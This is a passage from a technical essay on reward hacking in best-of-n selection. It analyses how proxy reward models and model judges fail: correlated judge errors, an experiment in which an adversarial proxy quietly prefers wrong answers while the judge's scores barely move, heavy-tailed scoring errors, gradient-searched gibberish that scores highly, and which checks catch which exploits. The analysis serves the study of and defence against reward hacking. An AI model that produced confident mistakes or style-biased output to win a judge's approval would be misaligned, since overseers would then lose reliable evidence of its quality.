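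$$\text{quality of a typical winner} \ge \text{quality of the best typical candidate} - 2\delta.$$

A winner that falls short by more than 2δ must be atypical. If δ is small, exploits that seriously harm quality will be anomalous, as the theory behind *From Curiosity to Caution* assumes. For a checker that accepts common wrong answers, δ covers the whole range from fail to pass, so the inequality guarantees nothing.

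Even an atypical exploit need not be conspicuous, as with an unusually long answer that a reader sees on its own.

### Proxies that imitate a judge

Developers often train a proxy to predict the verdicts of a judge, which may be a group of people or a stronger model. The proxy can go wrong by mispredicting the judge's verdict or by correctly predicting a mistaken one. In the second case, the judge is the observer least likely to notice the exploit.

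Suppose a judge wrongly approves 20% of a model's wrong answers, and a pass/fail proxy agrees with the judge on 80% of the wrong answers the judge approves and 80% of those it rejects. The proxy then accepts 32% of the wrong answers, and the judge would have approved half of those. If better training raises both agreement rates to 95%, the proxy accepts only 23% of the wrong answers, but the judge would have approved 83% of those. Better imitation therefore makes exploits rarer, but the judge would catch a smaller share of them.

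A different judge would help if its mistakes were different. With language models, they often aren't:

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a judge model tends to mark a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same wrong answer itself. Judges therefore overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.
- *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites evidence of substantially dependent errors across more than 350 models.
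- In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), judges from different providers had errors about as correlated as judges from the same provider. In up to 28% of comparisons between two systems, treating every judge's vote as independent produced a significant difference that disappeared once the test allowed for correlated votes.
- *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with specialized scoring models. The language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors of one specialized model.

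A mistake that many models make is likely to be common among the candidates and to be missed by both the proxy and a second model that reviews the winner. This is the strongest argument that exploits don't stand out, and it doesn't rely on the claim that frequent text looks ordinary.

In an informal experiment posted online, weak models, including a 1.6-billion-parameter Zephyr model, wrote solutions to competition mathematics problems. Classifiers built on weak models were trained on about 15,000 pairs of right and wrong solutions to tell them apart. Best-of-n then used the classifiers' scores to select solutions to 1,000 other problems. As n grew, the share of selected solutions that were correct often rose and then fell, even though the classifiers gave the selected solutions higher scores.

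The experimenter then replaced the proxy with one that secretly worked against correctness. For each candidate a, the new score was

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,R_{\text{weak}}(a) - \varepsilon\,R_{\text{strong}}(a),$$

where R_weak is the weak classifier's score and R_strong is the score of a better classifier built on DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL. In some runs, the true right-or-wrong label took the place of R_strong. With ε = 0, this is ordinary selection by the weak classifier. With a small ε, the proxy nearly always agrees with the weak classifier but prefers the wrong solution when two candidates are almost tied. Correctness dropped steeply as soon as ε rose above zero, while the weak classifier's average score for the selected solutions barely moved.

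The steepness arises because, when ε is small, the share of batches in which the choice changes is roughly proportional to ε, and so is the loss of weak score in each of those batches. The average loss of weak score is therefore roughly proportional to ε², while the loss of correctness is roughly proportional to ε. If 5% of the choices change and each change lowers the weak score by 0.01 points, the average weak score falls by only 0.0005 points, but accuracy can fall by up to five percentage points.

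The adversary in this experiment is deliberate, and there is no reason to expect an accidental error to favour wrong answers in every close call. The experimenter also warns against reading much into the results. It is unclear why anyone would use an untrusted reward model when the signal used to train it was available. The experimenter did not train the strong model to imitate the weak one, which might have changed the outcome. A real adversary might also control the model that writes the answers, and best-of-n doesn't capture what happens in training. The experiment does show that a judge's continued approval is poor evidence that quality hasn't changed.

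### When the scoring error is random

Both arguments assume that something about the text causes the proxy's error. A proxy can also overrate an output more or less at random, and then the shape of the error's distribution matters a great deal. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy score as V + X, where V is true quality and X is the error, and suppose that the two are independent. An error is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. If X is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, then

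$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid X+V \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V].$$

In that case, outputs with extremely high scores are on average no better than random samples. If the error instead has a tail lighter than any exponential, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of high-scoring outputs grows without bound as t rises.

Suppose quality has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Compare two kinds of error with the same mean and standard deviation, one of them normal and the other heavy-tailed, with a density proportional to exp(−3.31√|x|). (The constant only sets the standard deviation to 1.) An average output needs an error of 10 to score 10, and an output of quality 1 needs an error of 9. With normal errors, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as one of 10, so a high score is strong evidence of quality. With heavy-tailed errors, it is only 1.7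 times as likely, so the score says little about quality. The average quality of outputs with a given score works out as follows:

| Proxy score | Average quality, normal error | Average quality, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.17 |

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an earlier post on the same theory, describes the difference in terms of the most likely way to reach a high score. With normal distributions, a high score most likely combines a fairly good output with a fairly large error. With heavy tails, it most likely comes from an extreme value of either quality or error, and if the error has the heavier tail, the extreme value is nearly always the error.

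Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 candidates. In most settings, the standard deviation of quality was twice that of the error. With normal errors, the quality of the winners kept rising as the number of candidates grew. In five of six settings with moderately heavy-tailed errors, it peaked at around 100 to 1,000 candidates and then declined, and in the sixth it peaked much later. With an extremely heavy-tailed error, selection never noticeably improved quality.

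If the scoring error is independent of everything about the text, an output that wins because of it is practically a random sample from the base model, as if a hash had selected it, and only its score is unusual. This is a purer case of blending in than the one the base-rate argument describes, because the exploit has no distinguishing property that could be rare.

But reward models don't seem to behave this way. Kwa and colleagues used Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, to score 16,000 outputs from a Llama chat model. The scores looked approximately normal, which suggests but doesn't prove that the errors have light tails too. The researchers conclude that the fall in quality Gao and colleagues observed probably comes from errors that depend on quality.

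Errors that depend on quality can undermine selection even when they have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. In one example from the paper, quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 for outputs of quality between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from this mediocre group, because a mediocre output with a large error is far more common than an output of extreme quality. The paper gives the limiting quality as 0, but it is 1, because the best outputs in the mediocre group need the smallest errors to reach an extreme score. Either way, further selection stops improving quality, whereas with independent errors of the same size quality would improve without limit.

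*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* proves that if errors are independent, selecting for a high score is never worse on average than picking at random. Without independence it can be worse, even if the proxy is unbiased. For example, if the worst outputs get the most erratic scores, selection favors those that happen to be overrated, even though others are underrated.

A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* considers independence between error and true value implausible in the cases that matter most. A smile usually indicates a happy person, but not in a world full of lifelike dummies. For a reward model, the equivalent might be a confident tone, which accompanies correct answers until selection starts to favour confident mistakes. Such errors come from features of the text, so repeated selection shifts those features, and an observer with many outputs can measure the shift.

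### Stronger search finds stranger text

The most bizarre examples of overoptimized text come from methods that can move far from the base model. The garbled summaries that Stiennon and colleagues got from reinforcement learning, quoted in the last section, also resemble one another. The summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent both contain the phrase "despite tried reasonable compromise offer???". The researchers call the summaries low quality and "full of idiosyncrasies", though they still convey the rough gist of each post. Light training improved people's ratings, but by the end of training the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

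Reinforcement learning can produce such a style because each update makes rewarded phrases more common, so the next round of samples can use them even more. Kwa and colleagues saw this in a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model after they added an artificial, heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the". Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more "the"s than usual. Later its outputs were crammed with the word, and the proxy reward exceeded a billion. Best-of-n with the same proxy would return the sample with the largest bonus out of n samples from a model that had not been trained to repeat the word.

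Gradient search can find high-scoring text without a language model to write it. It starts from an arbitrary string and repeatedly swaps tokens, using the reward model's gradients to decide which swaps are likely to raise the score. Christian and colleagues searched for responses that a 2-billion-parameter reward model would score highly for a question about the best thing ever, and one result ended with "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" Many results were ungrammatical, and emojis were common. When the question asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the best single token was "LOVE", with a score of 4.6, while the word "LIFE" with the asterisks that begin bold text and a full stop scored 9.4. Best-of-n could also exploit this more familiar kind of bias, which favours certain formatting.

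Kwa and colleagues ran a similar search on Starling and measured how improbable the result was. The highest-scoring string had a surprisal of 1,340 nats under Llama 2 Chat, so best-of-n would need about 10^582 candidates to have a fair chance of drawing it. It scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary outputs. A model that returned this string 1% of the time and behaved normally otherwise would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, but its average score would rise by only 0.019. Best-of-n reaches that divergence with about 1.7 million candidates, and Kwa and colleagues note that selecting by score raises the score far more for the same divergence. So a search that finds very improbable text is not necessarily an efficient way to raise the average score.

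Best-of-n can find some of the weaknesses that such searches reveal. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) reports that one leading reward model overrated answers that merely repeated the prompt, another overrated gibberish in the middle of long texts, and a third overrated answers without punctuation. A raw pretrained model may well repeat a prompt or leave out punctuation, but a tuned model will rarely put gibberish in the middle of an otherwise sensible answer. Stronger searches show which outputs a proxy would reward, but whether best-of-n finds them depends on how often the base model produces them.

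### Which checks catch which exploits

Much of the disagreement comes from treating all exploits alike. Random scoring errors, style biases, plausible mistakes and glitch text need different checks.

A second, separately trained reward model is a good check on random scoring errors. Eisenstein and colleagues selected best-of-n winners with one reward model and scored them again with others. Reward models pretrained with different random seeds gave the winners much lower scores than the first model had. Models that shared the first model's pretraining overrated the winners more than the separately pretrained ones did. The researchers also selected summaries by the average score of five reward models. A larger reward model preferred the selected summary to an ordinary one 90% of the time when the five were pretrained separately, 87.3% when they shared pretraining, and 85.3% when a single reward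 model was used instead.

Averaging reward models does little to reduce a style bias they all share. In one of the team's examples, every reward model gave a high score to a wordy reply that failed to answer the question. The researchers suggest that reward models can extrapolate in the same wrong way on outputs unlike their training data, so their agreement on such outputs is not a sign of safety. Stiennon and colleagues measured one such bias by having people edit summaries to improve them. When the edit made a summary shorter, their larger reward model preferred the improved version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. Counting words across many selected outputs would reveal this bias, even though a single summary would look normal.

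Someone has to check the facts or the reasoning to catch plausible mistakes, because their wording and style may be ordinary. Glitch text is the easiest to catch if the surprisal test also flags text that is too probable, such as loops. It can also show up as an outlier in a reward model's hidden states, but not for every reward model.

The entries in this table are judgments based on the evidence so far, not measured detection rates:

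| Kind of exploit | Surprisal | Length and style over many outputs | Hidden-state outliers | Reader of one output | Separately trained reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scoring error | No | No | Rarely | No | Usually |
| Style bias | Rarely | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely | Often not |
| Plausible mistake | No | Rarely | Rarely | Only by checking the content | Sometimes |
| Glitch text | Usually, if the test flags both extremes | Sometimes | Often, in a suitable representation | Yes | Often |
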